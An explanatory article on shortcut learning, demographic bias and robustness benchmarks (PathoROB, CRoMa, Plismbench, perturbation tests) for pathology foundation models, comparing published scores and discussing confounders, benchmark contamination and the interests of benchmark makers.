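Stratified results can be hard to interpret even without that overlap. If a mutation makes a tumour look more abnormal, a high grade is one of the mutation's effects, and stratifying by grade removes part of the real signal. Even a model that relied only on the mutation's effects would do worse within each grade. But other mutations also raise the grade, so a model that relies on grade will still be wrong about many patients.

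A stratified test also works only for a confounder that someone has thought of and measured. Steiner and colleagues propose a method without this requirement, which fits a simple classifier to the embeddings and checks whether its behaviour stays stable on a group of patients with an unusual mix of outcomes. Across 16 cancer genes, the method's warning rate closely tracked the fall in performance within cancer types, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. For the gene *KRAS*, however, it rarely flagged foundation models whose embeddings carried only a weak signal, so a low warning rate may simply mean that the model is weak. In simulations where the unusual group didn't differ in the confounder, the method caught only 4 to 5% of the confounded cases.

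### When the strata are small

In the invented example, only 40 of the 1,000 tumours have the mutation without MSI, and these are the best test of whether the model can recognise the mutation itself. A hospital that tested 100 tumours would have about four of them. If the model found two of the four, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 7% to 93%. Even if it found 20 out of 40, the interval would run from 34% to 66%. Stratifying by grade and hospital as well would make the groups smaller still. Finding no clear fall in performance in such a small group is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

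An early deep-learning study, *Image analysis with deep learning to predict breast cancer grade, ER status* (Couture, Williams and colleagues, 2018), had a stratum like this. The team trained a model on 571 patients to predict oestrogen receptor (ER) status, which helps decide whether a patient gets hormone therapy. They tested it on 288 others, using up to four small tissue cores from each. High-grade tumours are more often ER-negative, so grade is an obvious confounder.

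| | Accuracy | ER-negative cores recognised | ER-positive cores recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grades | 84% | 260 of 343 (76%) | 88% |
| High grade | 77% | 239 of 297 (80%) | 69% |
| Low or intermediate grade | 91% | 21 of 46 (46%) | 95% |

A program that called every core in the last row's group ER-positive would have matched the model's 91%, which looks like the best result in the table. The model missed more than half of the group's 46 ER-negative cores, but the share it would miss in general is uncertain. Even if those cores were independent, the confidence interval for the share recognised would run from about 30% to 60%, and they may not be independent, because they could have come from as few as 12 patients.

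Couture and colleagues then retrained the model with weights that evened out the grades of ER-positive and ER-negative tumours. In the low and intermediate grades, it now correctly classified 28 of the 46 ER-negative cores but misclassified 69 ER-positive ones, up from 24. Overall accuracy fell from 84% to 80%. A developer choosing between the two versions by overall accuracy would have kept the one that relied more on grade.

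### Comparing with tumour grade alone

Pathologists already report the grade, so predicting from grade alone takes almost no extra work. The University of Warwick says that the AI systems were just over 80% accurate on certain tasks, compared with around 75% for grade alone. Based on the counts from Couture and colleagues, calling every high-grade core ER-negative and every other core ER-positive would have been right roughly 80% of the time, four percentage points below the model's accuracy.

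A lead of four or five points doesn't show where the extra accuracy comes from. The model may detect something about the biomarker that a pathologist can't see, or it may just grade more finely than a three-step scale allows. A more informative test is to fit one small model to the grade alone and another to the grade plus the AI score, then compare them on new patients. If adding the AI score doesn't improve the predictions, a hospital has little reason to pay for it as a biomarker test.

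A model that reads tumour grade instead of its intended target might still be useful if it grades consistently. In the study by Couture and colleagues, two pathologists classified the same tumours as high grade or not and agreed on 89% of them. A vendor offering such a model should sell it and test it as a grading tool.

### Differences between groups of patients

A patient's age, sex or ancestry can also be a confounder. Kun-Hsing Yu's team at Harvard Medical School tested four pathology models on slides from 20 types of cancer (*Cell Reports Medicine*, December 2025; summarised for the medical school by Caruso in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*). Accuracy differed by self-reported race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had more trouble distinguishing lung cancer subtypes in African American patients and in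 men, and breast cancer subtypes in younger patients.

The team offers three explanations. Some groups had fewer training slides, though gaps also appeared where the numbers were similar. Some cancers are more common in certain groups, and the models became better at diagnosing them in those groups. The models may also use the visible effects of a mutation as a stand-in for the type of cancer, and then do worse in populations where that mutation is rarer. This last explanation closely resembles the *BRAF* example.

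The researchers developed FAIR-Path to correct the gaps. It adds a contrastive step to training that teaches the model to emphasise differences between types of cancer and play down differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that it reduced the disparities by around 88%. A review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), gives the figure as "up to 88.5%", which would make it a best case. A gap can also narrow because accuracy falls for the group that had better results, so a hospital would want to see each group's accuracy before and after the correction.

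In an earlier study, standard corrections such as giving more weight to underrepresented patients in training barely helped, according to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*. Switching to self-supervised foundation models narrowed the gaps between patient groups without closing them, though some groups contained few patients.

Yu attributes the errors to models that extract demographic information from slides and rely on it. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) shows that slides contain this information. The study covers 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Averaged across organs, its models predicted sex with an AUC of 0.83, age group with 0.73 and self-reported race with 0.66. Comparing only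 patients with similar diagnoses lowered these averages by just 0.01 to 0.02. Mount Sinai stains and scans its routine slides centrally, so differences between laboratories are a less likely explanation than they would be in TCGA.

But Chen and colleagues point out that a model doesn't necessarily use the demographic information in its input, and that a gap in accuracy doesn't prove that it does. A model that never infers anyone's race can still do worse on a group with too few training slides. The 29% is therefore the share of tasks with unequal results, some of which may involve no demographic shortcut. The remedy depends on the cause, though the inequality matters to patients either way.

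### When a correlated cue is good enough

A model that predicts a biomarker from a correlated property can still be useful. The Warwick researchers think such models could be used in research, in screening candidates for drug development and in deciding which patients to examine first. They object to using them in place of molecular tests.

In the invented example, the model flags 220 tumours. Of these, 146 (66%) have the *BRAF* mutation, compared with 20% of all tumours. A laboratory that can't afford to test everyone could use the flag to decide whom to test first. But if it tested only the flagged patients, it would miss 54 of the 200 mutations.

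The same flag adds no information for a laboratory that already tests every colorectal cancer for MSI. Among tumours with MSI, 80% have the mutation, and the proportion is the same among those that are flagged.

The correlation also has to hold at the hospital that uses the tool. Suppose that at another hospital only half the tumours with MSI have the mutation, and everything else is the same. The model still flags 220 tumours, but only 42% of them are mutated. Scanning the slides again on a different machine wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model's output wouldn't change. The hospital would have to compare the flags with molecular results from its own patients.

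A correlation that holds on average can fail in a rare subtype. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* (2021) describes a model that classified most image tiles from mucinous breast tumours as negative for hormone receptors. Most mucinous tumours are positive, and the paper suggests that the training data included too few of them. If a hospital relied on that model instead of staining for the receptors, some of these patients could miss out on hormone therapy.

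## How is robustness measured, and how do current models score?

Most tests of robustness to differences between hospitals examine the embeddings directly, before anyone trains a downstream model. The tester takes tiles whose tissue class and hospital are known, runs them through the foundation model and checks which tiles end up close together. In a robust embedding, a tumour tile lies closer to tumour tiles from other hospitals than to normal tiles from its own.

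### Counting neighbours

De Jong and colleagues proposed a robustness index in January 2025. For every tile they took the 50 nearest neighbours, using cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. They counted how many neighbours had the same cancer type and how many came from the same hospital, and divided one total by the other:

$$R_k=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_j=c_i)}$$

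Here $y$ is the cancer type, $c$ is the hospital, $k$ is 50, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A result above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer type more often than they share a hospital.

The team calculated the robustness index on 2,000 TCGA tiles from five cancer types and five contributing centres. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and Phikon 0.84. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, so it was less robust than Phikon, which it replaced.

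This index has a drawback. A neighbour with the same class and the same hospital counts in both totals, so it pulls the ratio towards 1 without showing whether class or hospital brought the two tiles together. PathoROB, a benchmark that de Jong later helped to build, ignores such neighbours. It also ignores those that share neither class nor hospital. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give its formula as

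$$\text{RI}=\frac{\sum_i \text{SO}_i}{\sum_i(\text{SO}_i+\text{OS}_i)}$$

where $\text{SO}_i$ is the number of neighbours of tile $i$ with the same class but another hospital, and $\text{OS}_i$ is the number with another class but the same hospital. Tiles from the same slide as tile $i$ don't count as neighbours. The index runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a tumour tile has these ten nearest neighbours:

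| Neighbours | Number | Same class | Same hospital | Used in PathoROB's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, same hospital | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Tumour, other hospital | 1 | yes | no | yes, as SO |
| Normal tissue, same hospital | 3 | no | yes | yes, as OS |

Seven neighbours share the class and nine share the hospital, so the 2025 index is 7/9, or 0.78. PathoROB's index is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If 60 neighbours shared both properties instead of six, the 2025 index would rise to 61/63, or 0.97, and PathoROB's would stay at 0.25. For any given set of neighbours, the 2025 index is above 1 exactly when PathoROB's is above 0.5, so the two agree on whether more neighbours share the class or the hospital. However, PathoROB's index spreads the models much further apart.

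### What PathoROB contains

The Berlin AI institute BIFOLD developed PathoROB with the company Aignostics, LMU Munich and the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, came out as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. The benchmark has about 100,000 tiles in four datasets, which cover 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres. Grisi and colleagues mainly used three of the datasets, in this form:

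| Dataset | Classes | Centres | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | tumour or normal tissue in lymph nodes of breast cancer patients | 2 | 20,400 |
| TCGA 4×4 | four types of breast, colon and lung cancer | 4 | 5,760 |
| Tolkach ESCA | six classes of tissue from the oesophagus | 3 | 9,000 |

The fourth dataset, TCGA 2×2, consists of 94 small sets, each pairing two classes with two centres.

Every combination of class and centre has the same number of tiles, for example 5,100 tumour tiles from each of the two Camelyon hospitals, so knowing the hospital doesn't help to guess the class. If two tiles from the same hospital lie close together, this is due to the embedding rather than an unbalanced sample.

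An embedding of random numbers has an expected index of $(H-1)/\big((H-1)+(C-1)\big)$ when the data are balanced across $C$ classes and $H$ centres. This is 0.5 for Camelyon and TCGA 4×4 and 0.29 for the oesophagus tiles in Tolkach ESCA, so a model that scores 0.5 is no better than noise on Camelyon but clearly better on Tolkach ESCA.

Hospitals also differ in several technical ways at once. The two Camelyon hospitals, in Nijmegen and Utrecht, used different scanners, and Grisi and colleagues note that Utrecht's tiles are markedly more purple. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted Phikon-v2's embeddings for slides from five Dutch hospitals. Tiles from the three hospitals with the same scanner model formed a single cluster. The other two hospitals each had a different scanner model, and their tiles formed two separate clusters.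 For Phikon-v2, much of Camelyon's hospital signature may come from the scanner.

Linear probes trained on the embeddings identified the source hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy, depending on the model. BIFOLD says that all 20 models tested have robustness deficits. High probe accuracy shows that the hospital signature is present, but not how strong it is compared with the signal from the tissue. That relative strength differs between models in BIFOLD's plots of the Camelyon embeddings, where Phikon-v2's embeddings split first by hospital, whereas Virchow2's split first into tumour and normal tissue and then by hospital.

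The robustness index puts a number on this. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, the preprint's scores ran from 0.463 to 0.877.

### Comparing distances tile by tile

Grisi and colleagues object that the index leaves out most of the Camelyon tiles because of how PathoROB sets $k$, the number of neighbours. For each model, the tester finds the $k$ at which a vote among neighbours best predicts the tissue class, then uses the median of these values for all models. On Camelyon the median is 11. But 86 to 93% of a tile's selected neighbours share both its class and its hospital, and the index ignores those. The nearest neighbour that does count is typically about the 149th, so most tiles have none among their 11.

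The index excludes any tile with no informative neighbour among its $k$ nearest. On Camelyon, where $k$ is 11, this leaves only 10 to 46% of tiles, depending on the model. UNI's score uses roughly 2,000 tiles, while the score for CONCHv1.5, a later version of CONCH, uses about 9,400, so the two scores are based on different sets of tiles. The problem is much smaller on the other datasets, where $k$ is 71 or 61 and 67 to 100% of tiles count.

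Their alternative is the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa, which gives every tile a score. For each tile, the program searches outwards until it has found the five nearest tiles with the same class from another hospital, and the five nearest with another class from the same hospital. It averages the distances in each group and calculates

$$\text{CRoMa}_i=\frac{d^{\,\text{OS}}_i-d^{\,\text{SO}}_i}{d^{\,\text{OS}}_i+d^{\,\text{SO}}_i}$$

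Suppose the tumour tiles from the other hospital are at an average distance of 0.3 and the normal tiles from the same hospital at 0.2. The margin is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.5, or −0.2, so hospital affects the distances more than tissue type does. If the distances were the other way round, the margin would be +0.2. Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the margin, so models can be compared even though some spread their embeddings far more widely than others.

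CRoMa ranks the models much as the index does, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 on the three datasets. The missing tiles therefore haven't changed the overall order much, though they can make a comparison of two models misleading. For example, CONCH and H-optimus-1 have almost the same index on Camelyon (0.662 and 0.664), but their median margins are 0.20 and 0.08.

An even simpler test gives nearly the same ranking. Grisi and colleagues predicted each tile's hospital from a vote among its nearest neighbours. The accuracy of these predictions had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the index on Camelyon and −0.94 with the median margin. A laboratory that only wants to rank models could use this test alone, but CRoMa also shows which tiles are at risk.

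### Scores on Camelyon

Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology models and, for comparison, DINOv2-B, which Meta trained on ordinary photographs. The table shows nine of the 21. The two accuracy columns give the balanced accuracy of a vote among the 11 nearest neighbours.

| Model | Tumour accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Robustness index | Median CRoMa | Tiles with CRoMa of 0 or less | Tiles that count in the index |
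|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9% | 38% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 13% | 31% |
| H-optimus-1 | 98.6% | 97.8% | 0.664 | 0.08 | 22% | 17% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 0.20 | 23% | 36% |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 35% | 68% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37% | 13% |
| Midnight-12k | 97.6% | 97.7% | 0.478 | 0.11 | 35% | 20% |
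| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65% | 10% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93% | 17% |

UNI and Virchow2 recognise tumour with almost equal accuracy (98.2% and 98.8%), but their robustness indices are 0.108 and 0.806. The accuracy test can't reveal this difference because most of a tile's nearest neighbours come from the same hospital and have the same class, so their majority class is correct even if the embedding keeps the two hospitals completely apart. UNI's 98.2% therefore depends on labelled tiles from the same hospital. A finished tool used at a new hospital has no such tiles in its training data.

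A robustness index means little without an accuracy figure next to it, because an embedding with no information at all would score about 0.5. DINOv2-B has an index of 0.561, higher than UNI2-h's, but the lowest tumour accuracy of all 21 models. It is also the least accurate at identifying the hospital, so its embeddings carry less information about both the tumour and the hospital. On the four cancer types of TCGA 4×4, its index is 0.540, but its accuracy is only 60.7%, against 88.2% for the best pathology model.

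No model is robust on every tile. Even for GenBio-PathFM, an open model from 2026 with 1.1 billion parameters, 9% of Camelyon tiles have a margin of zero or less. Virchow2 and CONCH both have a median margin of 0.20, but the worst tenth of tiles averages −0.11 for Virchow2 and −0.20 for CONCH. Grisi and colleagues suggest that developers could check whether these worst tiles come mostly from one hospital or one kind of tumour, but they haven't tried it.

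### Why the dataset and the labels matter

The models differ most on Camelyon. Filiot and colleagues got these indices on three PathoROB datasets:

| Model | Camelyon | TCGA | Tolkach ESCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.838 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.703 | 0.812 | 0.918 | 0.811 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 0.858 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
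| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.622 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

Phikon-v2 averages 0.469 across datasets but does much worse on Camelyon, where about 98% of the neighbours counted in the score are tiles of the wrong class from the same hospital. A buyer should ask for the score on each dataset and look first at the one that most resembles the intended use.

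The index also depends on how finely the labels divide the tissue. Grisi and colleagues tested four slide-level models on 1,000 prostate biopsies, half from Radboud and half from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. With two classes, benign and cancer, Paige's PRISM had a median margin of 0.26 and the other three had negative medians. When the team divided the biopsies into six grade groups, all four medians were negative, from −0.47 to −0.09.

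The finer labels probably explain some of the change, but perhaps not all of it, because the six-group test also used 3,000 biopsies and a different design. Neighbouring grades look more alike than benign tissue and cancer do, while the two hospitals' slides differ as much as before. A good robustness index for telling tumour from normal tissue is therefore weak evidence that a tool will be robust when grading tumours.

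Both CRoMa and the index use the hospital as the confounder here, so a model that recognises microsatellite instability instead of a *BRAF* mutation could still score well.

### Altering the image instead

Another way to test robustness is to alter a tile and see whether a trained classifier still gives the right answer. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models and two older image networks this way in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*. Minhas also co-led the study of biomarker shortcuts.

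They trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen embeddings, for four tasks such as finding tumour in the colon or in lymph nodes. Then they altered the test tiles in eleven ways. Some changes affected pixels (noise, brightness, compression), some affected the stain, and some affected geometry or sharpness (rotation, cropping, blur). For each type of change and each limit on its strength, the software searched for the version that hurt the classifier most. The score, called the Perturbation Performance Index or PPI, is the average AUC over $L$ evenly spaced strengths:

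$$\text{PPI}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{AUC}(\tau_l)$$

If the AUC fell from 0.98 through 0.90, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.32 as the changes got stronger, the PPI would be 0.70. (An AUC can drop below 0.5 here because the software looks for the most harmful change.)

Changes to pixels did the most damage, with PPIs of about 0.4 to 0.6. Stain changes gave PPIs of about 0.6 to 0.75, and geometric changes, including blur, gave 0.8 to 1.0. EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2 and Phikon-v2 consistently ranked highest.

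Phikon-v2 is in that group even though the hospital dominates for 93% of its Camelyon tiles. The two tests measure different things, as an embedding with two numbers shows. The first number is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and the second is 5 for hospital A and 0 for hospital B. A tumour tile from A then lies at distance 1 from A's normal tiles and 5 from B's tumour tiles. Its margin is (1 − 5)/(1 + 5), or −0.67, which is worse than the median of any model in the Camelyon test. Yet a linear classifier that uses only the first number is always right, and a stain change that affects only the second number makes no difference to it.

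If the two hospitals had supplied opposite mixes of cases for training, the classifier would probably have used the second number as well. The neighbour-based measures show how prominent the hospital is in the embedding, while the PPI shows how well one classifier, trained on one set of labels, handles altered images. Real embeddings separate the two signals less neatly than the toy one. De Jong and colleagues found that tiles nearest-neighbour classifiers often misclassified because of the hospital were also harder for a linear classifier.

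The changes themselves differ too. Software alters one property at a time, whereas real hospitals differ in many at once.

Plismbench, a third kind of test, compares the embeddings of the same tissue under different real stains and scanners, without a classifier. Its score averages the similarity of matching tiles with the rate at which a tile's counterpart is among its ten closest matches. Alber and colleagues report scores for nine models, and Phikon-v2 is last with 19.6, compared with 46.4 for Virchow2. Phikon-v2's embeddings evidently shift a lot when the stain or scanner changes, so its high PPI must come either from a classifier that tolerates these shifts or from artificial changes that are unlike the real ones.

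The measures also give conflicting rankings for other models. H-optimus-0 beats Virchow2 on Plismbench by 52.2 to 46.4 but has a lower index on all three PathoROB datasets. UNI scores slightly higher than UNI2-h on Plismbench (38.5 against 36.0), but its Camelyon index in the same table is much lower (0.145 against 0.544). Virchow2 does well on every measure, which is a better reason to choose it than first place on one measure would be.

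Yajnik and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to a change of hospital. They grouped the tiles by the similarity of their embeddings, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, so the test tiles looked unlike the training tiles. The AUC was lower than with random splits, by amounts ranging from 0.02 on the colon dataset to 0.23 on PanNuke, a dataset of many tissue types. PanNuke's ordinary splits share patients between training and test data, so its starting score was probably too high. Virchow2, UNI2 and the H-optimus models lost about 0.07 on average. Phikon and the Hibou models were among those that lost more, up to 0.36.

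### Size, data and text

BIFOLD reports that larger models with more diverse training data did best on PathoROB, along with models that combine images and text. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness in the preprint. *HERO* (2026), which introduces a model trained on about 575,000 slides, finds a similar trend among six public models. Each doubling of the number of training slides adds roughly the same amount to the index. The HERO model scores higher than this trend predicts.

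There are big exceptions, however. Hibou-L was pretrained on more than a million slides but has the lowest median margin on Camelyon (−0.44). Phikon-v2 was pretrained on nearly ten times as many slides as Phikon, yet both have an index close to zero on Camelyon. GenBio-PathFM got its 0.842 with about 177,000 slides, which came from four collections, one of them from the same supplier as Hibou-L's. The greater variety may have helped, but GenBio-PathFM was also trained differently, and Grisi and colleagues say they can't separate the causes.

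Parameter count seems to matter less than the amount of training data. Yajnik and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.15 to 0.55 between parameter count and PPI, and no further gain above roughly 300 to 600 million parameters. A small model can even be more robust than the larger one it was trained to imitate. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues report a robustness index of 0.741 for H0-mini, which has 86 million parameters, and 0.659 for H-optimus-0, the 1.1-billion-parameter model it was trained to imitate.

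Training with text may help because captions usually describe the tissue and rarely the shade of the stain, so a model that has to match images to captions gains little from encoding which scanner was used. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, both trained on captions, had high median margins on all three datasets. But MUSK also learned from text, and its Camelyon index is only 0.366. All these comparisons are between finished models that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of any single difference.

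### When the test slides were in the pretraining data

Most benchmarks use public slides, and many foundation models are pretrained on public slides too. Nine of the 20 pathology models in Grisi and colleagues' comparison had TCGA slides in their pretraining data. Midnight-12k was pretrained only on TCGA slides, and both its results in the Atlas 2 benchmark tables and its robustness scores suggest that this may help it on TCGA tasks. It ranks seventh by median margin on Camelyon but first on TCGA 4×4, where its median margin is 0.40 and the runner-up's is 0.16.

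Grisi and colleagues checked this on oesophagus slides from Tolkach ESCA by comparing the TCGA cases, which they normally leave out, with cases from other sources. For each model they calculated the ratio $d^{\,\text{OS}}/d^{\,\text{SO}}$, which is above 1 when tissue class outweighs hospital. Midnight-12k's ratio was 2.5 times as high on the TCGA cases as on the others.

Every model did better on the TCGA cases, including DINOv2-B, which was not pretrained on pathology slides and whose ratio was 21% higher on them. The median increase was 36% for the nine models with TCGA in their pretraining data and 26% for the rest. Phikon, which like Midnight-12k was pretrained only on TCGA, had a 35% increase. Midnight-12k still had the highest median when the TCGA cases were left out.

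The overlap therefore probably exaggerates Midnight-12k's lead but doesn't fully explain it. Pretraining on the test slides doesn't guarantee a good score. GPFM's pretraining data included Camelyon slides, but its Camelyon index is 0.034. Camelyon is the safest of the three datasets for comparing models, because GPFM is the only one of the 20 whose developers report using it. Other models may have used it too, since some developers disclose only part of their data.

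### Atlas 2 and the makers of the benchmarks

Alber and colleagues report PathoROB scores for their own model, Atlas 2, that are the highest of any discussed so far. Its index is 0.940 on Camelyon, 0.879 on TCGA and 0.964 on Tolkach ESCA. Its average is 0.928, compared with 0.858 for Virchow2 in the same table. Most of the difference comes from Camelyon, where the earlier Atlas scored 0.785. Atlas 2 also leads on Plismbench, with 64.5 against 52.2 for H-optimus-0.

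Five of PathoROB's twelve authors also co-wrote the report on Atlas 2, which Aignostics sells. BIFOLD says Aignostics explicitly positioned Atlas 2 to address the weaknesses PathoROB exposed. A company that knows a benchmark this well can make design choices that favour a good score, even if it never trains on the test tiles. But Atlas 2 also leads on Plismbench, which other people built, so this is less likely to explain the whole result.

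PathoROB's tiles and code are public, so anyone can check the scores of models with downloadable weights. Alber and colleagues and Filiot and colleagues both reported a Camelyon index of 0.799 for Virchow2, and Grisi and colleagues reported 0.806. For UNI2-h, the first two teams reported 0.544 and Grisi and colleagues reported 0.515, perhaps because they used a shorter form of its embedding. Differences of a few hundredths between papers may therefore be due only to settings. Atlas 2 is available only by agreement with Aignostics, and neither Grisi and colleagues nor Filiot and colleagues tested it, so its scores still come only from the developer's own report.

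The other tests have makers with interests too:

| Test | Interests of its makers |
|---|---|
| The 2025 robustness index | De Jong did the work between jobs at Kaiko, where he had co-written a paper on training pathology foundation models, and Aignostics |
| Plismbench | Filiot and others published it in the same paper as H0-mini, their own model |
| Histoboard, a public leaderboard that includes PathoROB | Filiot's present company, Waiv, runs it and also releases models modified for robustness |
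| CRoMa | Van der Laak and Litjens report grants from the scanner maker Philips, and van der Laak also reports consulting fees from it |

Grisi's own model, Prost40M, ranks second to last on Camelyon by median margin, which is some evidence that the measure was not designed to favor it.

Claims to lead a benchmark also depend on which models are compared. *HERO*, from September 2026, claims first place on two robustness benchmarks, one of them PathoROB. Its reported index is 0.892, well below the 0.928 that Alber and colleagues give for Atlas 2, so the comparison presumably leaves Atlas 2 out. Scores near the top of the scale are also getting closer together, since *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) finds that modified versions of existing models converge towards about 0.9. A hospital considering Atlas 2 could ask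 Aignostics for the model's embeddings of PathoROB's public tiles and calculate the index and the CRoMa margins itself.

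## Do robustness scores predict errors on patients?

A robustness score describes an embedding, but a patient's result comes from a downstream model, which may or may not rely on the hospital signature in that embedding, depending largely on its training slides. PathoROB therefore includes a second kind of test, in which the tester trains many downstream models on the same material and varies only how strongly hospital and diagnosis are correlated. Grisi and colleagues reran this test on their 20 tile-level models to see whether CRoMa predicts how much accuracy each one loses.

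### Strengthening the link step by step

Cramér's V measures the strength of the link between hospital and tissue class. It is 0 if the hospital gives no information about the class and 1 if the hospital completely determines the class. For two hospitals of equal size, with equal numbers of cancer and benign slides overall, V is the difference between their shares of cancer slides. The invented hospitals A and B, with 90% and 10% cancer slides, have a V of 0.8.

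The tester begins with a training set in which V is 0 and raises it in steps to 1. With two hospitals, a V of 1 means that one supplies all the tumour tiles and the other all the normal ones. The total number of training tiles, the number from each hospital and the number in each class stay the same, so a fall in accuracy can't be due to a shortage of examples. At every step the tester fits linear probes to the frozen embeddings, using 20 random draws of the data. The test tiles are always balanced, so recognising the hospital doesn't help a probe classify them. At a high V, the tumour tiles most likely to be misclassified are those from the hospital that supplied mostly normal tissue for training, because the probe may call them normal based on their stain.

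PathoROB summarises the losses as the average percentage fall in accuracy. Grisi and colleagues point out that a fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79% then count as equally bad, at about −17%, although the first probe has lost everything it had above guessing and the second only about a third. They calculate instead

$$g(V)=\frac{a(V)-a(0)}{a(0)-\pi}$$

where $a(V)$ is the balanced accuracy at a given V and $\pi$ is the accuracy of guessing, and then average $g$ over the whole range of V. For a two-class probe that starts at 95%, a score of −10% means an average loss of 4.5 percentage points.

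Models with a higher median CRoMa lost less accuracy on all three tile datasets. When the test tiles came from hospitals that also supplied training tiles, the rank correlation was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on both TCGA 4×4 and Tolkach ESCA. Correlations for the robustness index were slightly lower, at 0.86 to 0.92. A developer who knows that the training data are unbalanced can therefore use either score to avoid the models most likely to learn the shortcut.

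On Camelyon and TCGA 4×4, though, Grisi and colleagues calculated the margins on the same tiles that they used for the probes, so we can't tell from those two correlations whether a score from one group of hospitals holds for another. On Tolkach ESCA, they used different tiles for the margins and the probes, and the correlation was just as high.

They repeated the test with whole slides, using the 1,000 prostate biopsies from Radboud and Karolinska. Each of the 11 steps used 400 slides for training and validation. A second test set was 324 biopsies from PAR, a collection from a Middle Eastern population. The table also includes MOOZY, a slide-level model pretrained on public collections.

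| Model | Median CRoMa | Loss at the training hospitals | Loss on PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.26 | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| MOOZY | −0.02 | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| TITAN | −0.30 | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −0.41 | −24.5% | −10.7% |

At the training hospitals, the two models with the lowest margins lost two to four times as much as the other two. But with only four models, a rank correlation at least as high as the observed 0.80 would occur by chance one time in six. MOOZY's pretraining data also included slides from the collection that supplied these biopsies, which may have helped it.

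Prov-GigaPath's result on PAR shows that a relative loss can be misleading. With perfectly balanced training data, its balanced accuracy was 54.8%, or 4.8 percentage points above guessing, so losing 10.7% of that margin lowers accuracy by only about half a point. The bigger problem for a hospital would be that the classifier hardly worked on these slides even with balanced training data.

### Hospitals that supplied no training slides

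A hospital that buys a finished tool usually hasn't supplied any of the slides used to train it. For tiles from such hospitals, the correlation between CRoMa and the losses fell to 0.64 on Camelyon, 0.85 on TCGA 4×4 and 0.77 on Tolkach ESCA. The robustness index had similar correlations with the losses (0.65, 0.84 and 0.84), so neither score has a clear advantage on these tiles.

Grisi and colleagues expected this, because results at an unseen hospital depend both on how much the probe relies on the shortcut and on how well it works on unfamiliar images. In the two-hospital example, a classifier trained on hospitals A and B scores a slide as more likely to be cancer if it looks like A's slides, and more likely to be benign if it looks like B's. If a third hospital's stain falls between the two, the shortcut may barely affect the scores. If the stain resembles A's, the shortcut raises the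 cancer score of every slide and causes false alarms. The same fragile embedding can therefore do well at one new hospital and badly at another.

MOOZY's accuracy on PAR even rose as the training data became more biased, which no measure of shortcut learning would predict. The smaller test sets may also add noise. Camelyon's unseen hospitals supplied 2,002 tiles, compared with 20,400 from the two training hospitals. The correlation is based on 20 models. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.64 would run from about 0.25 to 0.85, and models from the same developer are hardly independent.

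### Errors among nearest neighbours

The linear probes learn the shortcut because hospital and class are linked in their training data. De Jong and colleagues traced errors showing that a vote among nearest neighbours can go wrong because of the hospital even without such a link. For breast and colon cancer, each of the five hospitals supplied ten slides of each type and ten tiles per slide, so knowing the hospital didn't help to tell the two cancers apart. Yet more than 95% of Phikon-v2's closest misleading neighbours came from the tile's own hospital, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

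For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a fraction $f$ of the misleading neighbours are there because of the hospital signature and the rest are spread evenly over the five hospitals. Then $f+(1-f)/5=0.95$, so $f$ is about 0.94. A perfectly robust model might avoid fewer than 94% of these errors, because some of the tiles may be hard to classify anyway and would get other misleading neighbours instead.

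Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. With a linear classifier, Phikon-v2 identified the cancer type of 83.0% of tiles, compared with 75.4% for UNI2-h and 71.3% for UNI. The training and test tiles came from the same five hospitals, which hides the problem here as it does on Camelyon.

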